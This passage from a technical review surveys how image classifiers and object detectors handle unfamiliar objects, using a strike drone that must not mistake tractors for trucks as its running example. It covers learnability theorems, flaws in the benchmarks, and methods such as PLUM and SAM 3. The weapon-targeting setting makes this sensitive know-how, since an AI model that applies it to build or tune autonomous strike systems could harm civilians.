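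They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% confidence with a slightly lower one. This classifier set new records on four of six standard tests, using its highest logit as the familiarity score. A leading specialised method, which used generated stand-ins for unfamiliar objects, performed almost the same as the ordinary classifier when given the same improvements. Some of the reported progress in open-set training may therefore have come from comparing new methods with poorly trained classifiers.

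Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why networks with lower error tend to be better at finding new classes. They reason that a network with lower error should be better calibrated, and that better calibration should help it find new classes if low confidence signals a new class. The first step can fail, since Guo and colleagues found a more accurate network to be worse calibrated. The second can fail because a tractor, when tractors are a new class, can receive higher confidence than a half-hidden truck from a known class.

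Accuracy is also a limited guide to how well a network rejects unknown objects. Krumpl and colleagues later found that rejection stopped improving once accuracy passed that of the standard ResNet-50. Vaze and colleagues themselves found that one vision transformer departed from the trend, although its earlier training had included some of the "unseen" classes, which gave it an advantage. The correlation also doesn't show how many errors a network will make, and the best of several networks may still accept many tractors. For a drone, a well-trained classifier is the right starting point and a fair baseline for judging outlier training, but it still needs testing with unfamiliar vehicles.

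### Limits on what a network can learn

Each of these methods depends on some resemblance between the unfamiliar objects met later and something available in training. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined what is possible when the training data contain only known classes. They call the problem learnable if one algorithm approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, whichever of the permitted combinations of familiar and unfamiliar objects it faces:

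E_S[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

where S is a training set of n familiar examples, A(S) is the classifier that algorithm A learns from it, D is the combination of familiar and unfamiliar objects, R_D is the expected error, and inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest error any classifier of the chosen type could reach.

If every combination is permitted, the problem is not learnable for any non-trivial type of classifier. One reason is that known and unknown objects can look the same. For example, a truck and a tractor can produce the same few pixels when seen from high up. Any rule for those pixels is wrong for one of the two, and the better choice depends on how common tractors are, which a classifier can't learn from pictures of trucks.

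Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can remain unlearnable even when no image could show both a familiar and an unfamiliar object. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to classifiers of any type and to a weaker definition of learning that doesn't require knowing in advance how many examples will suffice. Any finite set of truck pictures is consistent with infinitely many possibilities, including one where an unseen shape is a rare truck and one where it is a tractor. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) again proves impossibility results for some settings, using a version of the theory adapted to the usual evaluation measures.

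Learning becomes possible again under further assumptions:

| Assumption | What it would mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| A minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar objects | No tractor comes within a fixed distance of any truck |
| The two groups don't overlap, and the probability of either familiar or unfamiliar objects changes smoothly, within a known limit | Trucks, for example, don't become suddenly common or rare after a tiny change in appearance |
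| The number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough | The camera can record only so many different images |
| One classifier can come close to the lowest error on familiar objects and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar object, with finitely many familiar distributions | Rejecting tractors, buses and wrecks never requires giving up real trucks |

Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure for these cases accepts an object only if it would be familiar in every possible world consistent with the training examples. If familiar and unfamiliar objects are guaranteed to be more than 1.5 apart, the procedure accepts everything within 1.5 of a training example. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, it accepts the new truck, at a distance of 1.1, and rejects the tractor, at 2.5. But the truck, at (8, 2), is only 1 away from the combine harvester, at (9, 2), so the guarantee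 does not hold. Once developers add that truck to the training set, the procedure accepts the combine harvester.

The assumption of finitely many inputs holds for any digital camera, but it doesn't help in practice. Even for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, the number of possible images is about 7,400 digits long. The theorem guarantees success as the training set grows, but it doesn't guarantee success with a training set that anyone could collect.

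A battlefield doesn't reliably meet the other assumptions either. Civilian and military trucks may share a chassis, a wreck may or may not count as a member of a class, and distance or smoke can hide the details that distinguish two vehicles. The theory also assumes that familiar objects in use follow the same distribution as those in training, but weather, sensors and viewing angles change. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable under suitable conditions for "far" objects, which differ greatly from the training classes, but may not be for "near" objects, which resemble them. They leave the theory of near objects as an open question.

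These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but a method may still perform usefully in a particular place. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, or because the worst cases in the proofs are rare. Outliers supply some of the missing information about unfamiliar objects, but the theorems still apply to kinds of object the outliers don't represent. A developer who claims that a drone will reject civilian vehicles therefore needs evidence about the vehicles in the area where it will be used, including those that most resemble its targets.

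## How object detectors handle unfamiliar objects

Researchers developed most familiarity scores and training methods for image classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image. A detector first has to find the objects, so it can miss an unfamiliar object, such as a tractor, before it computes any familiarity score. It can also make several errors in one image.

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to formally define open-set object detection and propose a test for it. Standard tests already counted false detections, but they did not separate those caused by unfamiliar objects from those caused by background texture. The researchers trained detectors on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 everyday classes, and ran them on pictures of other things, such as elephants, clocks and wrenches. In their examples, Faster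 R-CNN, a two-stage detector, reported a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, reported a cow with 0.77. In another example, a detector labelled plain background "train" at 0.86. These examples don't show how often such errors occur. Dhamija and colleagues concluded from their tests that detectors were far from solving the problem, even when trained with a background class.

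### From candidate box to known label

A detector starts with far more regions than there are objects in the image. Faster R-CNN uses a small network to propose regions that probably contain something, then classifies each one. YOLO detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes directly from a grid of positions. Both types learn to treat everything except known objects as background, so they may not draw a useful box around an unfamiliar object such as a cow. They probably will draw one around an unfamiliar tractor, because its shape and wheels resemble a truck's.

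The detector then has to discard regions without a known object. Early YOLO versions give each box an objectness score, which their designers describe as the probability that the box contains an object of a known class. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many unfamiliar objects, so it is closer to a measure of whether the box contains any object. It helps the detector discard background such as grass and sky, but often not an unfamiliar object such as a tractor.

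These versions multiply the objectness score by each class score to get the box's confidence. In the farm example, the numbers might be:

| Object | Objectness | Highest class score | Confidence | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.05 | 0.20 ("truck") | 0.01 | Discarded |
| Debris | 0.40 | 0.85 ("artillery") | 0.34 | Discarded |
| Tractor | 0.95 | 0.96 ("truck") | 0.91 | Reported as a truck |

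The detector discards the debris only because its objectness is low. If a lower pass raised the objectness to 0.70 and the class score stayed the same, the confidence would be 0.60 and the detector would report artillery. Newer versions such as YOLOv8 have no separate objectness score and use only the class scores.

Faster R-CNN has a "background" class, which it learns from regions without objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that detectors of this type don't discard a box just because "background" is its most likely class, since "background" can receive a higher probability than the correct class even for known objects. If a detector assigns 50% to "background" and 45% to "truck", and its threshold is 40%, it still reports a truck. The background class therefore can't serve as an "unknown" output without further changes.

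The last step in many detectors is non-maximum suppression, which deletes duplicate boxes. It usually measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose three boxes fit the tractor closely, with the labels "truck" at 0.91, "truck" at 0.84 and "tank" at 0.55. The detector keeps the first and deletes the second. If it compares only boxes of the same class, it also keeps the "tank" box and reports one tractor as two targets. If it compares all the boxes, it deletes the "tank" box too, which removes a sign that the label was in doubt. Suppression can also remove an unfamiliar object altogether. When a tractor stands close behind a real truck, their boxes may overlap so much that the detector deletes the tractor's box as a duplicate.

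A familiarity score normally comes after all these steps. It can change the tractor's label from "truck" to "unknown", but it can't recover the cow, which no longer has a box.

### The VOS benchmark

Most tests of familiarity scores in detectors use a benchmark that Du and colleagues introduced in 2022 with VOS, their method of training on virtual outliers. One detector learns the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and another the classes in BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. For each detector, the unfamiliar images come from COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. The benchmark counts every box on the familiar images as familiar and every box on the other images as unfamiliar. Testers compute the AUROC and FPR95 of the familiarity score from these labels.

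This procedure needs no labels for the unfamiliar objects, but it needs images without known objects. When Montoya and colleagues inspected the images, they found people or parts of people in 106 of them, dining tables in 142 and other known classes in four. The annotators had labelled the food and cutlery on many of the tables but not the tables themselves. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found that up to 13% of the objects in the "unknown" test sets belonged to known classes.

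Mistakenly including known objects in a benchmark's "unknown" images penalises good detectors. If those images contain 50 known objects and a detector finds 80% of them, the benchmark counts these 40 correct detections as errors unless the familiarity score rejects them. A detector that finds 90% makes 45 such detections, so finding more known objects can raise its measured error.

Wu and colleagues also found the opposite problem. Some of the familiar images used to set the threshold contain unfamiliar objects, such as camels and penguins. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes on these images, and 20 contain camels it has misnamed. A good familiarity score rejects the camels, but the benchmark counts these rejections as 20 false alarms. The threshold may reject only 5% of the boxes, or 50, which leaves 30 rejections for the 980 familiar objects. With correct labels, it could reject 49 familiar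 objects. The labeling mistakes therefore force a looser threshold, which lets through more unfamiliar objects later.

Other flaws make the results look better than they are. AUROC and FPR95 leave out images without a box, and the 59% mentioned earlier was only the worst of several cases. Montoya and colleagues found these shares for Faster R-CNN:

| Known classes | No box on COCO images | No box on OpenImages images |
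|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 36% | 27% |
| BDD100K | 45% | 59% |

The benchmark also doesn't check whether a box contains an unfamiliar object. In one picture, a detector missed camels and wrongly reported a car. A familiarity score that rejects the "car" counts as a success, although the detector still hasn't found the camels.

Labeling errors make a detector look worse, while ignored objects make it look better. The net effect probably differs between detectors, so small differences in the rankings are unreliable.

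### FindMeIfYouCan

Montoya and colleagues built a benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, to correct these flaws. They removed images with known objects, first with a program that used the existing labels and then by hand. For the PASCAL VOC classes, they sorted the remaining images into near and far sets and added new images to each. Near classes include zebras (close to horses), foxes (close to dogs) and laptops (close to televisions).

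For the driving classes, the benchmark excludes only images that show people. A comparison of all the sets using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, showed that the COCO and OpenImages pictures resembled driving scenes even less than the far set resembled PASCAL VOC, so the benchmark labels these pictures "farther". It has 7,767 images in total.

The "near" classes for an object can include things that are found with it but don't look like it. Those for "dining table" include spoons, carrots and bowls. A test on lookalikes alone might produce more open-set errors. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) draws its classes from one broad category at a time, such as "Animal" or "Vehicle". For a drone, a test with known and unknown vehicles would be more relevant than one with food and tableware.

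FindMeIfYouCan scores detectors using the labelled positions of unfamiliar objects. An object counts as found only if the detector flags a box as unknown and that box has an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5 with the object. If a box passes the IoU threshold but has a known label, it is an open-set error. If no box passes the threshold, the object counts as ignored. The paper divides each count by the number of labelled unfamiliar objects so that results can be compared between image sets of different sizes.

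On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of the near objects. For the farther objects, the average fell to about 9% with scores based only on features, and to about 3% with scores that used the detector's outputs, alone or combined with features. The farther tests also used detectors trained on different classes, so the fall can't be attributed to distance alone.

These averages include some scores that flagged almost nothing, so the results for individual detectors are more informative. The table gives the share of labelled unfamiliar objects in the COCO images that each combination misnamed as a known class or flagged as unknown. GEN is a variant of the entropy score.

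| Detector and score | Near, misnamed | Near, flagged | Far, misnamed | Far, flagged | Farther, misnamed | Farther, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, GEN | 27.2% | 16.5% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | 14.3% | 26.1% | 8.7% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| RT-DETR, maximum softmax probability | 2.9% | 20.8% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 15.4% | 11.8% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | 0.9% | 22.8% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 25.0% |

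The detector largely determines how many objects get a box, and the familiarity score determines how many of those boxes are flagged as unfamiliar. With YOLOv8, about 44% of the near objects had a fitting box whether the score was GEN or the maximum softmax probability. With GEN, about five percentage points more of the objects were flagged instead of misnamed. A better score can therefore reduce open-set errors considerably and still leave most unfamiliar objects unnoticed.

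Unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class are harder for image classifiers to reject than those that don't, but detectors find them more easily. A detector trained on horses is likely to draw a box around a zebra, so the system can compute a familiarity score for it, but the resemblance also makes the box more likely to keep the label "horse". Similarly, a drone's detector would probably be more likely to box a tractor than a cow, and more likely to mistake it for a target.

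The old and new measures gave very different pictures of RT-DETR. On the farther COCO images, the Mahalanobis score looked nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR95 of 5.0%, but the software flagged only a quarter of the labelled objects and ignored nearly all the rest. Only about a third of its flags fell on a labelled unfamiliar object. Some of the others may have fallen on real objects that nobody had labelled, which is a weakness of any test that relies on complete labels.

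Developers can lower the detection threshold so that fewer objects are discarded before the familiarity check. In the farm example, a threshold of 0.3 would keep the debris box, and the software could then flag it as unknown. But a lower threshold also lets through more weak boxes, and any that pass the familiarity check become false targets. Montoya and colleagues set each detector's threshold where it performed best on known classes, so their results don't show how well a lower one would work.

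### Fewer scores for YOLOv8

The speed of YOLO detectors makes them attractive for a small drone, but Montoya and colleagues could apply fewer familiarity scores to YOLOv8 than to the other detectors. Distance scores need a list of features that describes one object. Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR produce such a list for each box just before the final layer. YOLOv8 has no final fully connected layer and no set of features that belongs directly to one reported box. The researchers therefore describe only the maximum softmax probability, energy and GEN as usable with YOLOv8, because these scores need only the detector's outputs.

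The obstacle seems practical rather than fundamental. The detailed results in the same paper include some feature-based scores for YOLOv8. On the farther COCO images, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 7.8%, against 77.1% for the maximum softmax probability. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that adapted Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores to YOLO detectors. The developer then chooses which features to assign to a box, and this choice can affect the result.

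### Training detectors to ignore unfamiliar objects

Wu and colleagues changed the detector itself to reduce false detections on unfamiliar objects, which they call hallucinations. They further trained existing detectors on images of objects that share general features with the known classes but do not belong to them. For a truck detector, these could be tractors and buses. The detectors learned to treat such objects as background, which lowers the objectness scores they assign to similar objects. The work extends a 2025 conference paper by the same group that covered only YOLO.

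The method reduced false detections by 91% for a YOLO model trained on BDD100K. Across YOLO, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, it reduced them by 82% to 91% with the driving classes and by 72% to 86% with the PASCAL VOC classes. It doesn't depend on a separate familiarity score, though developers can add one to check the remaining boxes.

This reduction is useful for a drone that may strike, because a tractor without a box can't become a target. But the detector ignores the tractor rather than flagging it, so nothing triggers a human review. Developers would also have to measure separately whether the detector has started to miss real trucks that look like the new background examples, because a count of false detections doesn't show this.

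### Comparing boxes of similar size

PLUM, a method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2026, leaves the detector unchanged and adds a familiarity score to each box. It addresses two weaknesses of earlier distance scores, which often used features from the wrong layer and compared small boxes with large ones.

The method starts with the backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into features before the layers designed for the known classes. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the last stage produces 2,048 features at each position in the image. PLUM divides the box into a 7 × 7 grid, reads the features in each cell and averages them:

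φ(x, b) = (1/49) Σ_ij F_ij

where x is the image, b is the box and F_ij is the list of features in one cell. It then scales the average to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The class means come from the detector's own boxes on its training images, so the method needs no new labels or examples of unfamiliar objects.

Which layer the features come from has a large effect. On PASCAL VOC, with the rest of the method unchanged, the average AUROC was 93.0% using the last backbone stage and 65.0% using the last layer before the class scores. This fits the earlier explanation that a network trained to separate known classes can discard what makes other objects different.

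The distance also depends on the size of the box. In an invented example from the paper, the average distance is 10 for small familiar objects and 0 for large ones. Unfamiliar objects average 2 more than familiar ones of the same size. A single threshold that keeps 95% of familiar objects falls at about 11.3. It rejects about 10% of the small familiar objects but accepts nearly every large unfamiliar object, whose average distance is only 2. With a separate threshold for each size, the AUROC rises from 71% to 92%.

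PLUM therefore sorts boxes into four size levels:

k = min(5, max(2, ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh)/224)⌋))

where w and h are the width and height in pixels and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A square box is at level 2 if its sides are shorter than 112 pixels and at level 5 if they are at least 448. Each level has two groups, one for boxes that touch the edge of the image and one for the rest, because an object cut off by the edge also tends to have an unusual distance. Within each group, PLUM subtracts the average effect of box area and ranks the result against boxes from training images:

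u = (1 + number of reference boxes that look no more familiar) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference boxes in the group. If a new box has 999 reference boxes and only one looks no more familiar, u is 2/1,000, or 0.002. At a threshold of 0.05, the software flags the object as unknown. Under certain conditions, this ranking limits the share of familiar objects that the software wrongly flags in each group.

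When all boxes were ranked together, the share of familiar driving-scene boxes flagged at this threshold ranged from 0% to 36.6% across size groups. PLUM narrowed that range to 2.6–5.8%. As with false alarms across classes, the average rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one size is high.

The table gives FPR95 on the four pairings of the VOS benchmark, with Faster R-CNN as the detector. SAFE trains a small extra network on the detector's features.

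| Method | PASCAL VOC, COCO | PASCAL VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.0% | 74.6% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Energy | 57.4% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| VOS | 46.4% | 54.4% | 45.9% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 51.1% | 24.0% | 23.9% | 14.0% |
| PLUM | 44.2% | 29.3% | 24.4% | 13.9% |

PLUM is far better than the maximum softmax probability in every pairing, but SAFE matches or beats PLUM in three. Lee and colleagues found that SAFE was partly distinguishing the two image collections, which casts doubt on its results. They placed boxes on parts of the images without any detected object, where a sound score should have an AUROC of about 50%, and SAFE's AUROC differed from 50% by as much as 44 points. When the familiar objects also came from COCO, SAFE's AUROC against unfamiliar COCO objects fell by 28 points, while PLUM's hardly changed.

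This problem also affects PLUM. On PASCAL VOC with OpenImages, it had an AUROC of 73.5% on the boxes without objects, so its FPR95 of 29.3% is probably partly due to differences between the collections. The benchmark also leaves out objects without a box, so PLUM's results don't cover them.

PLUM detects some confident misclassifications but misses others. Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, but PLUM gave it a rank of 0.002, well below the threshold. A real horse had a rank of 0.92. A zebra that resembled a horse passed as familiar, although PLUM flagged other zebras, so its results can vary within an unfamiliar class. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han, 2022) also describes Faster R-CNN confidently labelling a zebra "horse".

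Lee and colleagues also tested PLUM on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, where the FPR95 ranged from 19.3% to 43.2%. They did not test it on YOLO, but it might avoid the difficulty that Montoya and colleagues had with YOLOv8, because it reads backbone features inside a finished box. PLUM also needs no second run of the network, which would help on a drone with little computing power.

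Box size is a greater concern. An 80-by-40-pixel vehicle in a drone's image falls into the smallest size level. On PASCAL VOC with COCO, PLUM's AUROC was 84.8% for the smallest boxes away from the image edge and 94.2% for boxes two levels larger. With the driving classes, AUROC was 95.9% for the smallest boxes, so small size alone doesn't make the method fail. But the unfamiliar objects in that test came from everyday photographs that don't look much like driving scenes, which probably made them easier to separate.

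All these tests used street scenes and everyday photographs, not drone footage. A tractor seen from the air has a small bounding box and closely resembles a known class, and the view from above may hide the parts that distinguish it from a truck.

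## Open-vocabulary vision-language detectors

A detector whose fixed list of classes doesn't include tractors can't label one correctly until developers collect pictures of tractors and retrain it. An open-vocabulary detector takes its classes as text, so a user can add "tractor" by typing it. If the user types "tank, truck, artillery, tractor, cow", the detector looks for all five, even if its training included no labelled boxes for some of them. But it still picks from the names on the list, so it can mislabel an object whose name isn't there.

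### Matching image regions to class names

These detectors build on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from very large collections of images and text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another turns text into an embedding of the same length. Training moves the two embeddings closer together in a shared space if the text belongs to the image and further apart if it doesn't, so the embedding of a truck picture should lie near the embedding of the words "a photo of a truck".

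Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, describe how a detector uses this space. It computes an embedding e for each candidate region and an embedding q_k for each name on the query list, the set of class names it has been given. It then compares them, often by cosine similarity:

s_k = (e · q_k) / (‖e‖ ‖q_k‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The name with the highest similarity becomes the label. Many models also multiply the similarities by a constant and apply softmax to get a confidence. The table gives invented similarities for two vehicles.

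| Name on the query list | Tractor | Burnt-out bus |
|---|---|---|
| "tank" | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| "truck" | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| "artillery" | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| "tractor" | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| "cow" | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Suppose the constant is 100. If the list contains only the first three names, the model labels the tractor "truck" with 99.7% confidence. With all five names, the label changes to "tractor" with 99.3% confidence, and "truck" drops to 0.7%, without any new training. The model still labels the bus "truck" with 99.1% confidence, because none of the five names fits it better.

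Even a vision-language detector trained on thousands of pictures of buses can't label a bus correctly if "bus" is not on its query list. Miller and colleagues therefore redefine the open-set problem for these models so that an object is unfamiliar if its class is missing from the list, whether or not that class was in the training data.

### A query list is still a closed set

Miller and colleagues measured open-set errors without new images by running every image through each model twice. In the first run, they queried all the dataset's classes and collected the correct detections. In the second run, they removed the classes that appeared in the image from the query list. For a photograph of a person beside a truck, they would remove "person" and "truck" but keep "bus", "car" and the rest. Every box in the second run was therefore an open-set error.

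The researchers tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 photographs from COCO, which has 80 classes. In the table, recall is the share of correct detections that a threshold keeps, and precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct detections rather than open-set errors. Where they tried several confidence scores, the table uses the one with the highest precision at 95% recall.

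| Detector | Correct detections | Open-set errors | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLDet | 14,751 | 112,923 | 21.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |
| OVR-CNN | 13,544 | 190,146 | 15.3% | 43.6% | 94.1% |
| RegionCLIP | 15,741 | 493,940 | 9.9% | 39.4% | 95.4% |
| ViLD | 16,011 | 1,485,600 | 8.4% | 16.3% | 97.3% |
| Detic | 14,670 | 495,200 | 8.1% | 42.2% | 95.0% |
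| CORA | 13,763 | 495,200 | 8.1% | 24.7% | 95.0% |
| OV-DETR | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 5.9% | 47.3% | 97.4% |

Even for VLDet, the best of the seven detectors, a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct detections (about 14,000 boxes) also keeps about 50,000 wrong ones, or about ten per photograph. For OV-DETR, the figure is about 48 wrong boxes per photograph.

The raw error counts look worse than they are because the researchers set no minimum confidence. The counts of 1,485,600 and 495,200 equal exactly 300 and 100 boxes per photograph, so four of the detectors seem to return a fixed number of boxes for every image, however weak the match. Some boxes probably cover background instead of an object. Another cause of the low precision at 95% recall is that many correct detections have low confidence, so a threshold low enough to keep them also lets in many low-confidence errors.

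A stricter threshold removes most of the errors but also many correct detections. At 95% precision, the best detector kept just under half of its correct detections, and ViLD kept about a sixth. A drone using such a threshold would strike fewer tractors but also miss many trucks.

AUROC barely reflects the problem. OV-DETR has the highest AUROC in the table but the lowest precision at 95% recall. It produced about 94 errors for every correct detection, so even a small share of those errors outnumbers the correct detections.

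Miller and colleagues also tested six image classifiers, including CLIP, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At 95% recall, between 46.2% and 58.4% of the accepted answers were correct. At 95% precision, the classifiers kept at most 11.1% of their correct answers. Their main weakness was that many of their errors had very high confidence, the opposite of the detectors' main weakness.

In the test, raw similarity was worse than softmax for all five classifiers that allowed the comparison. For CLIP, the AUROC was 72.2% with raw similarity and 79.7% with softmax. Raw similarity could still help catch the bus in some cases, because it keeps the overall level of the similarities, which softmax ignores. For example, a real truck might have a similarity of 0.32 to "truck", compared with 0.27 for the bus.

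The detectors' accuracy on the listed classes did not reliably predict their open-set performance, whereas Vaze and colleagues found that the two were correlated for classifiers. ViLD was the most accurate of the seven detectors but had the smallest area under the precision-recall curve.

### Negative queries and longer lists

Most of the seven detectors already include a negative query, an extra entry that stands for "none of these". ViLD uses the word "background", and several others use an all-zero embedding. Miller and colleagues tested whether adding more negative queries would help. They tried random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and random embeddings drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the real class-name embeddings. If a region matches a negative query better than any real class name, the model rejects it.

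The effect varied greatly between detectors:

| Detector and added queries | Correct detections | Open-set errors | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR, none | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 43.0 |
| OV-DETR, 100 random words | 13,433 | 239,118 | 40.1 |
| OV-DETR, 100 random embeddings | 14,699 | 356,380 | 42.6 |
| Detic, none | 14,670 | 495,200 | 39.1 |
| Detic, 5 random embeddings | 10,070 | 6,346 | 30.6 |
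| Detic, 100 random embeddings | 371 | 0 | 0.7 |

OV-DETR benefited most clearly. Adding a hundred random words removed 84% of its errors and 15% of its correct detections, and raised its precision at 95% recall from 5.9% to 27.0%. Adding a hundred random embeddings removed all of Detic's errors but left it almost useless, with 371 correct detections in nearly 5,000 photographs. Random words lowered ViLD's precision. The researchers found no feature of the detectors' design or training that clearly explained these differences.

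With the classifier ImageBind, 2,500 random words cut errors from 50,000 to 22,872, but accuracy on listed classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. With CLIP and ALIGN, 500 random words mainly caught errors that already had low confidence. The geometry suggests this result for a near object. A nonsense word would need a similarity above 0.27 to reject the bus in the invented example, and there is no reason to expect "braxl" to be that similar to a bus.

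A real name such as "bus" is a more targeted negative, so a user might try to list everything the drone could see. Miller and colleagues tested longer lists on the classifiers, though not on the detectors. They added names from WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning, choosing names that were related to the ImageNet classes but not too closely. As the list grew, the classifiers became worse both at naming familiar images and at separating them from unfamiliar ones. Each added name is another label that an image could wrongly match.

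This result may overstate the harm for a drone. The test counted every wrong name as an error, but mislabeling a combine harvester as a "tractor" can still keep a drone from attacking it. Adding names of non-targets to the list helps whenever it prevents the software from labeling a civilian object "truck", even if the label it uses instead is inexact. The added names may also cause the software to mislabel real trucks, and the test did not measure this tradeoff. No list can include an object that its author didn't think of.

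### Models that can return nothing

The seven detectors predate 2025. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) introduced Meta's model of the same name, which takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object. It handles one phrase at a time, so object names don't compete. Given the phrase "truck", the model decides whether the image contains one, and finding none is a normal result.

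SAM 3 splits that decision in two:

p(object i matches the phrase) = p(object i matches | phrase is present) × p(phrase is present)

The second factor, the presence score, is computed from the whole image by a separate part of the model. By default, SAM 3 reports objects whose combined score is at least 0.5. Suppose the prompt is "truck" and the image shows a field with only a tractor in it. If the tractor's own score is 0.8 and the presence score is 0.3, the product is 0.24, and SAM 3 returns nothing. But every object in the image shares the same presence score. If a real truck then drives into view and raises that score to 0.98, the tractor's combined score rises to 0.78, and SAM 3 reports it as a second truck. The presence score could therefore protect least against this error when tractors and trucks appear together.

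Training on hard negatives helped more than adding the presence score. Hard negatives are phrases for things that are not in the image but that an earlier version of the model was likely to accept. Carion and colleagues measured how well the model judged whether a phrase was present, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The result was 0.44 without hard negatives, 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with thirty, while accuracy in outlining the objects hardly changed. In a separate comparison, adding the presence score raised the result from 0.77 to 0.82. As with outlier exposure, the model learned something from examples of what to reject that it could not learn from examples of the known classes.

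Older tests don't show whether a detector can recognize that a named object is absent. The table compares average precision on COCO with cgF1 on the new SA-Co/Gold benchmark, where many phrases name something absent from the image. cgF1 multiplies the accuracy of the outlines or boxes by the accuracy of the presence decision, and counts only predictions with confidence above 0.5. OWLv2, Grounding DINO, LLMDet and DINO-X are other open-vocabulary detectors.

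| Model | COCO average precision | SA-Co/Gold cgF1, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| OWLv2 (strongest version tested) | 46.1 | 24.5 |
| LLMDet | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| DINO-X | 56.0 | 22.5 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| People | not reported | 74.0 |

LLMDet nearly matches SAM 3 on COCO but gets only about an eighth of SAM 3's score on the new benchmark. This may be partly because LLMDet reports objects that aren't in the image, but it could also lose points by failing to recognise rare phrases or by giving correct detections confidences below 0.5. Meta built SAM 3 and the benchmark, and used similar methods to collect the training and test data, which probably favours SAM 3.

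Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) measured the "none" answers directly in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*. They used unusual prompts such as "shadow", "mirror" and "camouflaged object", and ordinary object names for some of the cases where the object was absent.

| Model | Responds when the named thing is present | Returns nothing when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3 with the presence score fixed at 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
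| SAM 3 after further training on these tasks | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 82.8% | 38.4% |
| Sa2VA-8B | 99.8% | 14.2% |

Grounded SAM 2, which uses Grounding DINO to find objects, returned a result for more than 60% of absent objects. Sa2VA-8B, which includes a large language model, almost always returned one. SAM 3 rejected 99.6% of absent objects, but this figure overstates its ability to recognize absence, because two of the three sets of absent cases used the prompts "camouflaged object" and "salient object", which SAM 3 rarely accepts even when they are correct. After further training, SAM 3 responded to nearly every object that was present and still rejected 86.7% of those that were absent.

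Ordinary object names are more relevant to a drone, and the results for them are better. UNVEIL, a version of SAM 3 adapted by the same researchers, returned nothing for 98.0% of the names of objects verified as absent from the image. The further-trained versions of SAM 3 did about as well. But the test did not require the image to contain a lookalike, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model would ignore a tractor when the prompt is "truck".

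YOLO-World and YOLOE, open-vocabulary detectors in the fast YOLO style, would be easier to run on a drone. The results for Grounding DINO and SAM 3 are a poor guide to how YOLO-World and YOLOE behave when the named object is absent, because that depends heavily on training and on whether a model decides separately if the object is present.

### Lookalikes and wording

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested a harder case, in which the prompted object is absent but the image suggests it. They edited photographs so that an object remained in place but the edit suggested a different name, then prompted models with both the correct name and the misleading one. Three people checked the resulting 2,146 cases. The edit changed the object's surface in 1,111 cases (such as a suitcase painted like a giraffe), its surroundings in 593, and its material in 442 (such as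 a cloud in the shape of an aeroplane).

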